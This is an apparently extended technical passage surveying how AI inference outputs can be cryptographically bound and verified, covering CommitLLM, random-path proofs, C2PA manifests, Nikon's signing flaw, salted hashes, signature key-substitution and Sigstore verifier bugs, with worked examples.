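The risk of losing a deposit deters cheating for small savings much better than cheating for a single large gain. If an operator saves $1 by using a cheaper model and risks a $999 deposit, challenging one answer in a thousand is about enough to deter it. If a false security review is worth $1 million to somebody and the deposit is also $1 million, more than half of such reviews would need a challenge.

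### CommitLLM: opening part of the trace

A checker can avoid a full rerun by examining pieces of a committed trace. FlashProve-Next does this inside a zero-knowledge proof, while the designs in this section reveal the selected numbers. One of them, *TensorCommitments* (2026), reports an overhead for the service of 0.97% of a single pass through the model. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) notes that such a commitment can still contain invalid computation outside the part the checker examines.

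LambdaClass's *CommitLLM* is for open models. The service runs the model normally and returns a receipt that commits to the prompt, configuration, sampling randomness, number of tokens and execution trace. When a customer challenges the answer, the service reveals the trace for the chosen tokens and layers.

Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying large matrices of weights by activations, y = Wx. CommitLLM checks this with a shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm. The checker picks a secret random vector r and computes v = rW once, in advance. Afterwards, it only has to confirm that

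r · y = v · x

If the matrix W has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and x = (5, 6), the correct result is y = (17, 39). If r = (2, 1), then v = (5, 8), and both sides of the equation equal 73. A false result of (17, 38) gives 72 on the left and fails the check. A service that knew r could submit (18, 37), which also gives 73, so the checker has to keep r secret. Real checks choose r from a vast range, so the service is extremely unlikely to guess it.

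CommitLLM is almost certain to catch errors in these multiplications, and it recomputes several other steps exactly. It accepts an approximate match for attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, because ordinary GPU arithmetic doesn't repeat exactly there. On two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, more than 99.8% of the attention values differed by at most one step on an 8-bit scale, and the worst differed by 8 or 9 steps. A dishonest service could alter attention values by that much without being detected. A routine audit also checks only a sample of the stored data on earlier tokens, while a deep audit opens all of it.

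Recording the trace slows generation by 12% to 14%. This excludes the time needed to finalise the commitment, which is longer and which the prototype adds to the customer's wait. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems, whose researchers developed the protocol with LambdaClass, says a routine audit of Llama 70B, covering ten layers, takes 1.3 milliseconds per token on an ordinary processor. A full audit of one token takes about 10 milliseconds. The service must also keep the trace for as long as it accepts challenges, because nobody can use the receipt to audit the computation once the trace is deleted.

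### The Offchain Labs proofs: one random path

In March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues from the blockchain company Offchain Labs and several universities posted *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. Its protocol trades even more certainty for speed.

1. The service publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. For each request, it runs the model and sends the output with a commitment to every activation.
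3. The checker replies with a random value, which selects one number in the output and a path back through the layers to the input.
4. At each layer, the service reveals the selected activation, the activations that feed into it and the relevant weights.
5. The checker confirms that each selected activation follows from its inputs, a_j = φ(Σ w_ij · a_i), where φ is a fixed function, and that the revealed numbers match the commitments. The next step of the path goes to one of those inputs, chosen at random.

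The team first considered checking random activations from anywhere in the network. Two related models often differ little in their early layers, so many of these checks would pass. A complete path always includes the late layers, where the differences are larger, and ends at the input, which the service can't change.

The team compared the protocol with an earlier zero-knowledge system, zkLLM, on the same computer, using Llama-2-7B.

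| | Offchain Labs protocol | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Time to commit or prove | 5.8 milliseconds | 388.3 seconds |
| Time to check | 12.44 milliseconds | 2.36 seconds |
| Size of proof | About 3.4 MB | 183 kB |

In exchange, the protocol gives up full soundness, the guarantee that a false output will fail the check no matter how the service cheats. Its formal analysis covers only the case where a service runs a different model and commits honestly to that model's activations. This case includes the common fraud of selling a cheap model as an expensive one. In the main test, the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B differed measurably in every block, by an average of about 0.013 in the first block and 0.267 in the last.

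The team also tried to forge activations that would fit the correct model's weights. None of about 3.5 million paths came close to passing. These tests covered only attacks the team devised, but the chance of catching a simpler attack can be calculated. If a service falsifies one activation in a layer of N, a single random path finds it with probability 1/N. For a layer of 4,096, a checker would need about 2,840 paths for an even chance of finding it. At 3.4 MB per path, that could require nearly 10 GB of data for one answer. The team leaves full soundness for language models as an open problem.

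The protocol also needs a live challenge, because a service that knew the path in advance could prepare for it. If the software firm forwarded a completed check, the prospective customer couldn't tell whether the firm and the service had chosen the path together, so the customer would have to send a new challenge.

Anchuri and colleagues offer a second protocol for customers who can hire two services, at least one of which is honest. If the services' answers differ, they compare their traces by repeatedly halving the stretch in which they disagree. For a computation of a million steps, this finds the first disputed step in about 20 rounds, and the customer checks only that step.

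### Who is able to check

| Design | Who can check | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | A holder of the weights | Prompt, answer, fingerprints and a machine that can run the model |
| Token-DiFR | A holder of the weights | Prompt, answer, seed, sampling rules and a machine that can run the model |
| Activation-DiFR | A holder of the weights | As for TOPLOC, plus the shared random matrix |
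| EigenAI | Anyone can ask for a challenge; the committee reruns the request | Request, seed, the same type of GPU and identical software |
| CommitLLM | Anyone with the public weights | Receipt, opened trace and an ordinary processor |
| Offchain Labs | Anyone with the model commitment | Prompt, answer and a live reply from the service |

Customers of an open model can meet these conditions, or pay somebody who can. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't even require the customer to have a GPU. The customer hides three test tokens in the prompt and encrypts it in a way that still lets the service compute on it. A trusted party has published the logits that the genuine model gives for many such tokens, so the customer only has to compare the returned logits with the published ones. Rounding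 changed these logits by a total of at most 10.9, whereas 8-bit quantization changed them by at least 3,499. However, computing on encrypted prompts is still very slow, and the test covers only the hidden tokens, so a service that skips one token at random will usually pass.

The customer with the security review has neither model A's weights nor the firm's code, and the service doesn't disclose the seed or the hidden instructions. Karvonen and colleagues say that their methods can't verify services with closed weights. The Offchain Labs protocol doesn't require the checker to hold the weights, but every check reveals some of them along with the activations, which the owner of a closed model is unlikely to accept.

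Defenders of the fourth view reply that the service could let an auditor or regulator, rather than the customer, rerun selected requests on its premises, with the real weights and under a duty of confidentiality. *IMMACULATE* (2026) shows that the auditor may not need to see the weights. The service publishes a hash of its model and returns a commitment to the logits with every answer. The auditor poses as an ordinary user and, after receiving the answers, identifies itself and demands a proof that the committed model accounts for them. The service needs to store only about 1 kilobyte per token, and it generates the proofs, which take a lot of computation, only for the few requests the auditor selects.

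This answers the objection for the service as a whole, but not for a particular review, because an undercover audit shows only how the service treated the auditor's own requests. A confidential rerun could show more about that review, but only if the firm shows the auditor its code and the service has kept the seed, the settings and the exact version of model A. The customer would then rely on a signed statement, as in the first view, but from an auditor who gains nothing by naming the wrong model.

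## Which output is bound: bytes, text, tokens or images

The four views also differ in what they treat as the output. A signed or attested record usually contains a hash of bytes. Proofs and reruns work with tokens, which the model handles as numbers. The customer sees text or an image. The same review exists in all these forms, and a successful check on one doesn't by itself verify the others.

In AIR, the record format for attested hardware, `response_hash` covers the answer as the attested program defines it. Tsyrulnikov notes that those bytes may differ from what the model produced.

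### One review in several forms

Suppose the security review contains the lines "One serious flaw." and "Four minor flaws." Linux text files usually end each line with one byte, 0A in hexadecimal, while many Windows programs use two, 0D 0A. If the firm opens and saves the review in such a Windows program, the file gains a byte per line and its SHA-256 digest changes. The check then fails although no word has changed, and the failure looks the same as if "serious" had been changed to "minor".

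AEX's canonical JSON doesn't remove differences in line endings inside a text field, because they are part of the content. The two sides could agree to ignore line endings, or all spacing, before they hash, but then nobody could detect later changes to what they ignored. Spacing rarely matters in prose, but in Python, indentation determines which commands run under which conditions. If the review suggests a Python fix, an attacker could change what the fix does by moving one line to the left.

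Binding the exact bytes doesn't guarantee what the reader sees either. The firm could publish the genuine review on a web page and use a separate style sheet to hide the paragraph on the serious flaw. The hash of the review would still match. The customer's program should therefore display the text it has just hashed, instead of relying on the firm's page to display it.

Different token sequences can spell the same text. A tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and gives each piece a number. Suppose "serious" is 812, "ser" is 95 and "ious" is 340. Then (812) and (95, 340) both spell "serious". A tokenizer would normally choose 812, but a model that writes one token at a time can produce 95 and then 340. A proof for (95, 340) doesn't hold for (812), so a customer who has only the text and tokenizes it again may reject an honest review. Token-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues'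 rerun method, also needs the original tokens because it scores each one.

A token sequence converts to exactly one string, so the service should send the token numbers with the proof. The customer's program then checks the proof against the numbers, converts them to text and compares the result with the review.

The conversion from tokens to text is only as reliable as the vocabulary. If a different vocabulary mapped token 812 to "minor", the proof would still succeed but the text would be false. Song's FlashProve-Next therefore commits to the tokenizer together with the weights.

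Song also specifies how the request is converted to tokens. The service tokenizes control markers, ordinary text and tool results separately, and only the control segments can produce control tokens. Without this rule, a line in the firm's source code that contained a control marker could end the customer's message early and turn the code after it into instructions. For an attached image, the request encoding binds both the file's bytes and the preprocessing version, because the model often receives a resized copy.

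### How much of the answer the record covers

A record can use the right form but cover only part of the answer. FlashProve's default policy checks a single token, and Ticong warns that verifying part of a reply doesn't authenticate the rest.

Whether a partial proof protects the unproved text depends on that text's position. Suppose a proof covers only token 500 of a 1,000-token review. The proved statement includes the preceding text as context, so the firm can't alter tokens 1 to 499 without breaking the proof. But the proof shows only that model A would continue that text with token 500, not that model A wrote the text. Tokens 501 to 1,000 are outside the statement, so anyone can rewrite them.

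As with reruns, the verifier should choose which positions to check, and only after the service has committed to its answer. Suppose the verifier picks 100 of the 1,000 positions at random. If a cheaper model agrees with model A's top choice at 80% of positions, and the positions are independent, its answer passes with probability 0.8^100, or about one in five billion. A single forced word still goes undetected 90% of the time, much as it does in FlashProve-Next.

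Other omissions are harder to see. A record that hashes only the request and the visible answer leaves out the thousands of tokens of reasoning that model A may produce before it writes the review, and any call it may make to a program that scans code for known flaws. It also leaves out the system prompt, the instructions that the service places before the customer's request. The check therefore succeeds even if the system prompt tells the model to describe every flaw as minor.

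The separate hashes that Tsyrulnikov suggests for a later version of AIR could also cover the system prompt, retrieved documents and the log of tool calls. Each record could include the hash of the previous one, so that the records of a long conversation form a chain. Customers would still have to trust the attested program to fill in these fields correctly, and could check only the hashes of data they have. A hash of a secret system prompt would still help in a dispute, because an auditor could demand the prompt and check that it matches the hash.

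Song's proof statement covers hidden prompts and hidden reasoning without revealing them. It does not cover text from other models, such as a summary that a service may show in place of the reasoning. The service would have to commit to the summarising model separately. The proof also does not cover whether tool results are true. If the scanner wrongly reports that the payment module is clean, the proof shows only how model A responded to that report.

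The verifier has to insist on full coverage, because a partial record can have a perfectly valid signature. The customer's program could apply these rules:

- Fix the list of required parts before sending the request, and reject a record that lacks any of them.
- Require a signed statement that a part is empty, such as "no tool calls", so that nobody can pass off an omission as an absence.
- Compare the number of proved tokens with the number in the whole reply, including the token that ends it. Otherwise somebody could cut off the last paragraph.
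- Show the reader only the text that the record covers, or clearly mark the rest.

For a closed model, the customer may have to accept commitments to the hidden parts without seeing those parts. A commitment is still better than a record that omits them, because it prevents the service from changing its account of them later.

### How a picture keeps its record

People often share images, audio and video outside the service that made them, so the records have to go with the files. The most developed standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The details here follow version 2.3 of its specification, dated 5 January 2026.

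C2PA's record is called a manifest. It contains statements about the file, such as which tool created it, and a claim that lists the hashes of those statements. The issuer signs the claim. A standard manifest must contain exactly one hard binding, which is a hash of the file's content.

The manifest usually sits inside the file, and a file can't contain a hash of all its own bytes, because inserting the hash would change them. The hard binding therefore excludes the manifest from the hash. In the specification's example, the excluded range starts at byte 9,960 and is 4,213 bytes long. The verifier hashes bytes 0 to 9,959 and everything from byte 14,173 onwards, and compares the result with the signed value.

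An attacker might try to hide data in the excluded range, so the verifier must confirm that it contains only the manifest and padding. An issuer may also exclude some of the file's metadata, such as the setting for the picture's rotation. Someone could then change that setting to turn the picture on its side, and the hash would still match. The verifier reports the extra exclusions but doesn't reject the file because of them.

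For video, the issuer can hash the file in pieces and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree, which lets a player check each piece before showing it. The player also has to warn the viewer if pieces arrive in an unexpected order.

C2PA version 2.3 extended manifests to plain text documents. The issuer encodes the manifest as a run of invisible characters within the text. The verifier removes them, converts the rest to a standard Unicode form and hashes it. This gives "é" the same encoding whether a program stored it as one character or as "e" plus an accent. The conversion doesn't change line endings, so the review saved on Windows would still fail verification. A paragraph that a customer copied on its own would also be rejected, ideally with a note that the text looks like a fragment.

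### Finding a lost record

When a website shrinks or recompresses an uploaded picture, nearly every byte changes and the hard binding fails. The website may also delete the manifest. For these cases C2PA has soft bindings, which depend on what the picture shows instead of its raw bytes. A soft binding can be a fingerprint, which is a short summary of the picture's visual features, or an invisible watermark in the picture. If somebody has kept a copy of the manifest in an online store, a verifier can use either to find it.

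A soft binding has to survive some changes to be useful, so it can't detect all of them. Suppose the security review includes a chart, and someone changes a 9 to a 0 in one label before uploading the chart. A fingerprint that still matches after recompression may well still match after this edit. The verifier would then find the genuine manifest and might display it beside the false chart. C2PA forbids using a soft binding as a hard binding.

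The search can also return the record of an unrelated picture. If fingerprints have 64 bits and the store accepts up to eight differing bits, two random fingerprints match with a probability of about 2.8 in ten billion. In a store of a billion records, a picture with no record of its own then has about a 24% chance of matching at least one. Real pictures resemble each other more than random bits do, so the true rate could be higher. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more of the recompressed copies.

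A soft match is therefore a lead that the verifier can follow up by obtaining the original file and checking the hard binding. The verifier can also compare the picture with the thumbnail that many manifests include, although a small thumbnail may not show the altered digit.

### Nikon's signed forgery

Even with a perfect hard binding, a camera can sign a picture it didn't take. On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released new software for its Z6III camera with an "Authenticity Service" that signs photographs under the C2PA standard. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack showed how to make the Z6III do this.

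Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* describes the test. Horshack used a camera without the signing feature to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" He moved the memory card to a camera with the feature and selected the multiple exposure mode, which overlays one picture on another. He then took the second exposure with the lens cap on. The second camera produced the first picture, unchanged, with a valid signature. A public verification tool accepted it as genuine.

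Nikon suspended the service on 5 September. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025), Nikon didn't identify the fault in its notice, but the multiple exposure mode was almost certainly responsible. Nikon later announced that it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports. A software fix alone would not have been enough, because pictures already signed through the flaw would still have passed verification, as Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates* points out.

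Revocation also affects honest photographers who had relied on the same certificates, and it may miss some forgeries. The specification lets a verifier skip the online check for revoked certificates, and a picture with a trusted time stamp from before the revocation can still pass. Nikon would have to backdate the revocation to invalidate forged pictures with such a stamp.

Every hash check passed in this case because the file contained exactly the bytes that the camera had signed, but the camera had signed pixels from a memory card as if its own sensor had recorded them. C2PA (2025) says in a white paper that its specifications don't define how companies implement them. An AI service could make the same mistake if its signing program accepted text from any source and labelled it as the model's output. To rule this out, a reviewer has to trace every route by which content can reach the signing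 step.

### When a hash gives the answer away

Publishing a hash can reveal a short answer. Suppose the firm asks only whether version 5.0 has a critical flaw, keeps the answer private and puts the record in a public log. Anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and see which digest matches. Allowing for capital letters, full stops and line endings takes a few dozen attempts.

A longer answer is no safer if most of it is predictable. If the service always uses the same form letter and fills in only a flaw count from 0 to 99 and one of five severity levels, there are 500 possible letters, and a laptop can hash them all in a fraction of a second.

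Mixing in a secret random value s, called a salt, prevents this. The record then contains H(s, answer), and with a 16-byte salt an outsider would have to try up to 2^128 values for each possible answer. Tsyrulnikov suggests using either the verifier's nonce or a random value that the issuer keeps as the salt. The nonce is a poor choice for AIR because the record contains it, so anyone who obtains the record can again guess the answer.

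But a customer who has the review without the salt can no longer recompute the hash. If only the issuer has the salt, it can block every later check by losing or withholding the salt. Tsyrulnikov therefore requires any format that uses salts to specify how authorised verifiers receive them. For the security review, the service can give the salt to the firm, which sends it to the customer with the review. The salt reveals nothing more to the customer, who can already read the answer, and strangers who find the record in the log can't learn anything from the hash.

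Salts also make it possible to reveal only part of a document. C2PA allows a random salt of 16 or 32 bytes in each statement of a manifest. An editor who reuses a photograph may remove some statements about it, such as its location, but never the hard binding. The hash of the removed statement remains in the signed claim. If the editor removes the salt too, nobody can recover the location by hashing a list of likely places. Similarly, the AI service could hash the review's summary and its code excerpts separately, each with its own salt. The firm could then disclose the summary and keep the excerpts secret, and the customer would still see that the review had another part.

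### Choosing what to bind

The right form depends on what happens to the output before somebody checks it, and on which changes would do harm.

| Use | What to bind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A program acts on the answer | The fields that the program acts on, in canonical form | Gateways often rearrange the rest |
| The firm passes on a security review | The exact bytes of the original file | One changed word can hide a flaw |
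| A customer disputes which model wrote a text | The token numbers, the tokenizer and all hidden inputs | Proofs and reruns work on tokens |
| A picture circulates online | A hash of the original file, plus a fingerprint or watermark | Websites recompress pictures and may delete the manifest |

An operator could settle most cases with a test. They would send genuine outputs along every route the outputs normally take, such as email, PDF export or upload to a website, and count how many the check rejects. They would then list harmful edits and count how many the check accepts. Luo and colleagues did a limited version of this test for coding assistants.

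The two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. If the check wrongly rejects the security review, the customer has to ask the firm for the original file, but if it wrongly accepts an edited one, the customer may install software with a serious flaw. Binding the exact bytes is therefore better for the review, even if the check often rejects harmless copies. For a news picture, a byte hash alone would reject almost every copy that readers see, so publishers also need a soft binding. Before relying on it, they should measure how often a search returns the wrong record, and how often it returns the right record for an altered picture.

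## Can a genuine record be attached to another output or another name

Even when both sides agree on which bytes to hash, an attacker can try to attach a genuine record to a different output or name. The firm that sells payment software might want its record to match a more favorable security review, or want a review by model B to pass as model A's. Cryptographers test whether a design prevents this by describing the attack as a game with exact rules for winning.

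### The binding game

1. An honest issuer creates a key pair, and the attacker learns the public key.
2. The attacker obtains as many genuine records as they like. For each one, a referee notes the request x, the output y and the model m.
3. The attacker presents a record together with a request x\*, an output y\* and a model m\*.
4. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts, although the issuer never made a record for that combination.

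Substitution changes the output y, relabelling changes the model name m, and presenting a genuine answer under a different question changes the request x. This game does not cover replay, because an old record still matches its own request, output and model.

An attacker who wins has either forged a signature or reused bytes that the issuer signed for another combination. Reuse can succeed in three ways, so there are four cases.

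| How the attacker wins | What should prevent it | Work for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Signs new bytes without the private key | Unforgeable signatures | About 2^128 steps for Ed25519 |
| Finds two outputs with the same hash | Collision resistance | About 2^128 hashes for SHA-256 |
| Finds two sets of fields that produce the same signed bytes | Length prefixes and labels | Almost none if the encoding is careless |
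| Changes a field that the verifier doesn't compare | The verifier's program | None |

SHA-256 has 2^256 possible digests, but finding a collision takes far fewer attempts. An attacker who computes 2^128 digests can compare about 2^255 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^-256, so the chance of finding a match is roughly 40%. A billion machines that each computed a trillion digests per second would need about 11 billion years to compute that many. The software firm would need far more attempts, about 2^256, because it must match the digest of the one review that the service signed.

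Unforgeability doesn't protect against a dishonest service, because the service owns the private key. Such a service could try to make one record that the verifier accepts for two different outputs. If it succeeded, it could give the firm a review that calls a flaw "serious" and claim in a later dispute that the record belongs to a review that calls it "minor". The binding therefore depends on the other defences.

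### Two sets of fields, one string of bytes

Suppose an issuer joins the model's name and version into one string and signs its hash. A cheap model called "A-mini", version "5", then gives the same string, "A-mini5", as a model called "A", version "-mini5". An intermediary can therefore move the boundary between the two fields without changing the hash. The customer's program joins the fields again, finds that the hash matches and displays "Model: A".

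Writing the length before each field prevents this. The genuine fields become "6:A-mini1:5" and the false ones become "1:A6:-mini5", so their hashes differ. A separator such as a comma is safe only if no field can contain a comma. Fields of fixed size need no prefix, because there is only one way to divide them. Tsyrulnikov puts a four-byte length before each text and key in the digest that ties an AIR key to Intel's hardware, but not before the version number, which always takes four bytes.

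Standard tools exist for this job. Kelsey, Chang and Perlner (2016), in *SHA-3 Derived Functions*, define TupleHash, a hash function for lists of strings. According to tiny-keccak's *Struct TupleHash*, the documentation of one implementation, it gives ("abc", "d") and ("ab", "cd") different digests. For signatures, many software tools use an envelope format called DSSE. *package dsse* defines the bytes that the signature covers as a label followed by the type and the content, each with its length in front. If the type is "review" and the content is "One flaw", the signer signs

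DSSEv1 6 review 8 One flaw

An encoding must also distinguish a missing field from an empty one. A service might give the model its usual tools when the request has no `tools` field, but no tools when the field contains an empty list. Song therefore encodes a missing field, a null value, an empty string and an empty list differently.

One of AIR's methods for hashing a model may have a gap. `sha256-concat` joins the weight files in order of their names and hashes the result. The draft doesn't mention file lengths, so moving some bytes from the end of one file to the start of the next would leave the hash unchanged. The altered files would probably fail to load, which makes the gap hard to exploit. The alternative, `sha256-manifest`, avoids the gap by hashing a list with a separate hash for each file.

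### Labels for different uses of a hash

Length prefixes don't stop an attacker from presenting a hash made for one purpose as a hash made for another. The Merkle tree that lets one hardware quote cover four reviews is an example:

root = H(H(L_A, L_B), H(L_C, L_D))

L_A and L_B are the 32-byte hashes of two reviews. Anyone who knows them can join them into a 64-byte file and present it as an output. If the program hashes outputs and pairs of hashes in the same way, the file's hash is H(L_A, L_B), which is already in the tree. The file then passes verification against the signed root, even though no model wrote it.

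A program that expects encrypted data might accept 64 random-looking bytes, though nobody would mistake them for a security review. The remedy is domain separation, which means starting the input to each hash with a label for its purpose, like the tags in AEX. If the hashing program puts "output" before each output and "pair" before each pair, the 64-byte file no longer matches.

Song adds each number's position in the computation to the labelled hash, so a dishonest prover can't present a correct number from one layer as the result of another. Guan also records whether an output commitment covers a single object or a complete stream, so nobody can confuse the two.

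### One signature, two keys

The usual definition of an unforgeable signature is also a game, in which the attacker may ask for signatures on any messages they choose and wins by producing a valid signature on a new message under the same public key. *Seems Legit* (Jackson, Cremers and colleagues, 2019) points out that this definition does not rule out an attacker constructing a new key pair under which an existing signature is also valid. This is possible in several common schemes.

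A toy version of RSA, an older signature scheme, shows how. A signature s is valid for a digest h if

s^e mod n = h

where n and e form the public key. Suppose n is 33, e is 3 and the review's digest is 5. The issuer's signature is 14, because 14^3 is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33.

The attacker looks for another n that leaves the same remainder and finds 913. The attacker knows its factors, 11 and 83, and can compute the matching private key. The signature 14 now appears to come from the attacker. With n = 391, which is 17 × 23, the same signature is valid for a different digest, 7. Real keys are hundreds of digits long and harder to construct, but the attack remains possible.

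A scheme that prevents this has a property called exclusive ownership. It has two forms, depending on whether a second key is paired with the same message or a different one.

Anyone can sign a false review with their own key, so constructing a second key for an existing signature is useful only where people treat that signature as evidence of who signed. For example, if a public log contains last year's signature on a security review, a rival service could construct a key that verifies the signature and claim the entry as its own. Jackson and colleagues describe a more serious case in an early draft of ACME, the protocol websites use to obtain security certificates automatically. Attackers could have used key substitution to obtain certificates for any website that relied on the issuer Let's Encrypt.

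Adding the signer's name to a message does not always stop an attacker from claiming the signature. Jackson and colleagues discuss a key-exchange protocol whose designers added the name for this purpose. Researchers later found that an attacker could construct a key that made the signature valid for an altered message containing the attacker's own name. Automated analysis had missed such attacks because the tools modeled each signature as valid under only one key. With a more realistic model, Jackson and colleagues found new attacks on two protocols declared secure in earlier analyses.

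Records should therefore use a scheme with exclusive ownership, and the verifier should obtain the issuer's key before looking at the signature. Ed25519, which AEX and AIR both use, has this property. RSA and DSA don't, and ECDSA has it only if everyone uses the same fixed base point. *The Provable Security of Ed25519* (Brendel, Cremers and colleagues) treats unforgeability and resistance to key substitution as separate requirements, and notes that nobody had previously proved these properties in detail for Ed25519, despite its wide use.

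### A key that accepts every message

Ed25519 has a different weakness that helps a dishonest issuer. A verifier checks the equation

S·B = R + k·A

where A is the public key, B is a fixed point on a curve, and R and S make up the signature. The message affects only k, which is a hash of R, A and the message. If the issuer chooses as A the point that acts like zero, then k·A is zero for every k. The message drops out of the equation, and one signature is valid for any text.

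Seven other points cause similar trouble. In 2019, Jackson and colleagues found that the widely used LibSodium library rejected these points, but Go's standard library accepted them. AIR requires verifiers to reject them both as public keys and as the R part of a signature, and its sample records include a test for each. A verifier for AEX should do the same, because the suspected service may choose its own key.

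AIR also requires S to be within a fixed range. Otherwise, somebody could turn one valid signature into another for the same message. This can't change the output, but it could mislead a program that recognises used records by their signatures. Jackson and colleagues attribute the loss of millions of dollars at the Bitcoin exchange Mt. Gox to signatures that could be altered in this way.

### A stolen key with somebody else's quote

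AIR's draft uses the term "key substitution" for another attack, which exploits a verifier that doesn't tie the signing key to the hardware's quote.

1. The attacker breaks into the attested program and extracts its private key.
2. The attacker obtains a new quote that doesn't contain this key, perhaps from a machine running different software.
3. The attacker signs false records with the stolen key and puts the hash of the new quote in `attestation_doc_hash`.

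The signature is valid and the hash matches a genuine quote, so a verifier that checks nothing else will attribute the review to software that had no part in it. Requiring the quote to contain the signing key, as the second view does, stops the attacker from passing off records as another program's. The attacker can still use the stolen key to sign records as the original program.

### Why a key needs a single purpose

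A genuine signature can also come from another protocol that uses the same key. Suppose the AI service uses its record key to log in to another company's server, and does so by signing whatever challenge the server sends. A dishonest server could send the exact bytes of a record for a false review as its challenge. The service would sign them, and the server would have a valid record without stealing the key.

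Labels can prevent this only if every protocol that uses the key signs its own label first, so an AIR key may sign only AIR records. A program that needs another key must create it separately, with its own hardware attestation.

AIR adds two safeguards against similar confusion. The signed part of each record fixes the signature algorithm, so an attacker can't switch the verifier to a weaker one. Verifiers must also reject any record whose unsigned header isn't empty. Otherwise, an intermediary could add a false model name there, and a poorly written program might display it as if it were signed.

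### Proofs whose challenge leaves something out

A mathematical proof of inference has no signing key, but a similar mistake can attach it to a different output. The verifier checks the computation at random points derived from a hash, a method known as the Fiat–Shamir transform. The hash has to cover the entire public statement as well as the prover's commitments.

Suppose the output consists of two numbers, a and b, and the verifier checks the value of a + bt at a random point t. The correct output is (1, 3), so the committed computation gives 1 + 3t. If t comes from a hash that covers the commitments but not the output, anyone can calculate t before choosing which output to present. If t is 4, the correct value is 13, and an attacker can replace the output with (5, 2), because 5 + 2 × 4 is also 13. The old proof then supports a false output, and the attacker didn't need the model's weights.

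If the hash covers the output, changing (1, 3) to (5, 2) also changes t. At t = 10, for example, the committed computation gives 31 and the false output gives 25, so the check fails. Real systems use far larger numbers and more complicated equations, but a long answer also gives an attacker many more values to adjust.

In April 2022 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed errors of this kind in several open-source proof libraries. The libraries left public values out of the hash, which allowed dishonest provers to forge proofs. Trail of Bits named this family of flaws Frozen Heart.

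The public statement in Song's FlashProve-Next includes the model commitment, the request, the response, the session, both sides' nonces and the thresholds for bad computation. It also includes the usage figures the service reports. If the hash left out those figures, a service might be able to attach an existing proof to a bill for more reasoning tokens.

### Verifiers that accepted the wrong record

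Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, has had several bugs in which the cryptography worked but the verifier failed to compare the right things. Its main tool, Cosign, can bundle a file's signature and the signer's certificate with the entry from Rekor, Sigstore's public log of signatures. The verifier has to check that the signature matches the file, that Rekor signed the log entry, and that the entry describes this particular file, signature and certificate.

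Cosign skipped the last of these checks, according to GitHub's *Cosign bundle can be crafted to successfully verify a blob* (2022). The advisory gives a simple demonstration:

1. Create two random files of 50 bytes and sign each one.
2. Replace the log entry in the first file's bundle with the entry from the second.
3. Ask Cosign to verify the first file with the mixed bundle.

Cosign printed "Verified OK" even though the public log entry belonged to a different file from the one being checked. The entry was therefore worthless as evidence that somebody had signed this file. The bug didn't let an attacker change the file, because Cosign still checked the file's own signature.

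The same advisory describes three other bugs. Cosign sometimes ignored instructions to accept only a particular signer, so a certificate issued to anyone else would also pass. In the other two cases, an invalid bundle or log entry made the program stop early and report success. The suggested workaround for the mixed bundle could expose users to one of these bugs. Version 1.12.0 fixed all four.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) reports that the mixed-bundle bug came back when a later reorganisation of the code removed the protection. An attacker who had compromised a user's identity or signing key could sign a malicious file and attach an unrelated log entry, so the victim would find no trace of that signature in the log. With default settings, Cosign 2 was vulnerable but Cosign 3 wasn't. The developers fixed the bug in version 2.6.2 and added tests to catch it if it returns.

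The clearest case of substitution was in Sigstore's Ruby library. GitHub's *sigstore-ruby verifier returns success for DSSE bundles with mismatched in-toto subject digest* (2026) explains that the verifier ran twelve checks. The one that compared the file's digest with the digest in the record correctly returned a failure, but the main program ignored the result. An attacker with a valid record for file A could therefore present that record with file B. The other eleven checks succeeded because none depended on the file's contents. Version 0.2.3 fixed the bug, which had no workaround.

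A fourth advisory, GitHub's *Cosign's verify-blob-attestation reports false positive when payload parsing fails* (2026), describes a form of relabelling in which Cosign could print "Verified OK" for one type of statement when the user had told it to accept only another. In the security review, a signed statement that somebody had scanned the code for viruses could have passed as a statement that model A had reviewed it. Cosign could also accept a statement whose contents it couldn't read. Versions 3.0.6 and 2.6.3 contain the fixes.

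None of the four advisories reports an attack that used these bugs. They are still good evidence that binding can fail in mature security software and that a fixed bug can return.

They also suggest that mixing genuine parts tests a verifier better than changing a random byte in a record. A changed byte usually breaks a signature, and the resulting rejection can hide the absence of another check. The 2022 demonstration combined only genuine parts. Developers of AI records could do the same by making records for two requests, swapping one component at a time, and confirming that the verifier rejects every mixture.

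### How a subject digest is meant to work

The Ruby library was checking a statement in the in-toto format, which many software tools use for signed claims about files. A statement for the security review could contain:

| Field | Content in this example |
|---|---|
| `subject` | The SHA-256 digest of the review, with an optional file name |
| `predicateType` | An identifier meaning "security review by an AI model" |
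| `predicate` | The hashes of the request, model and configuration |

The issuer signs the complete statement. The customer's program hashes the review and looks for that digest in the statement's `subject` field. Under in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, files are matched by digest alone, so a shortened review still won't match if someone renames it "review-5.0.txt".

The specification lets the verifier decide which hash functions to accept. A subject can have digests from several functions, and a match on any one digest is enough. Suppose a statement contains both a SHA-256 digest and a SHA-1 digest. Researchers have produced collisions for SHA-1, an older function, so an attacker could try to prepare two files with the same SHA-1 digest, obtain a statement for one and present it with the other. The customer's program should accept only digests from functions that are still secure.

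Using the format also doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the digest. According to the documentation on pkg.go.dev, in-toto's Go library leaves validating every field to the programs that use it. A developer who reads the statement and verifies its signature still has to write or call the code that compares the digest.

### A true hash beside a false name

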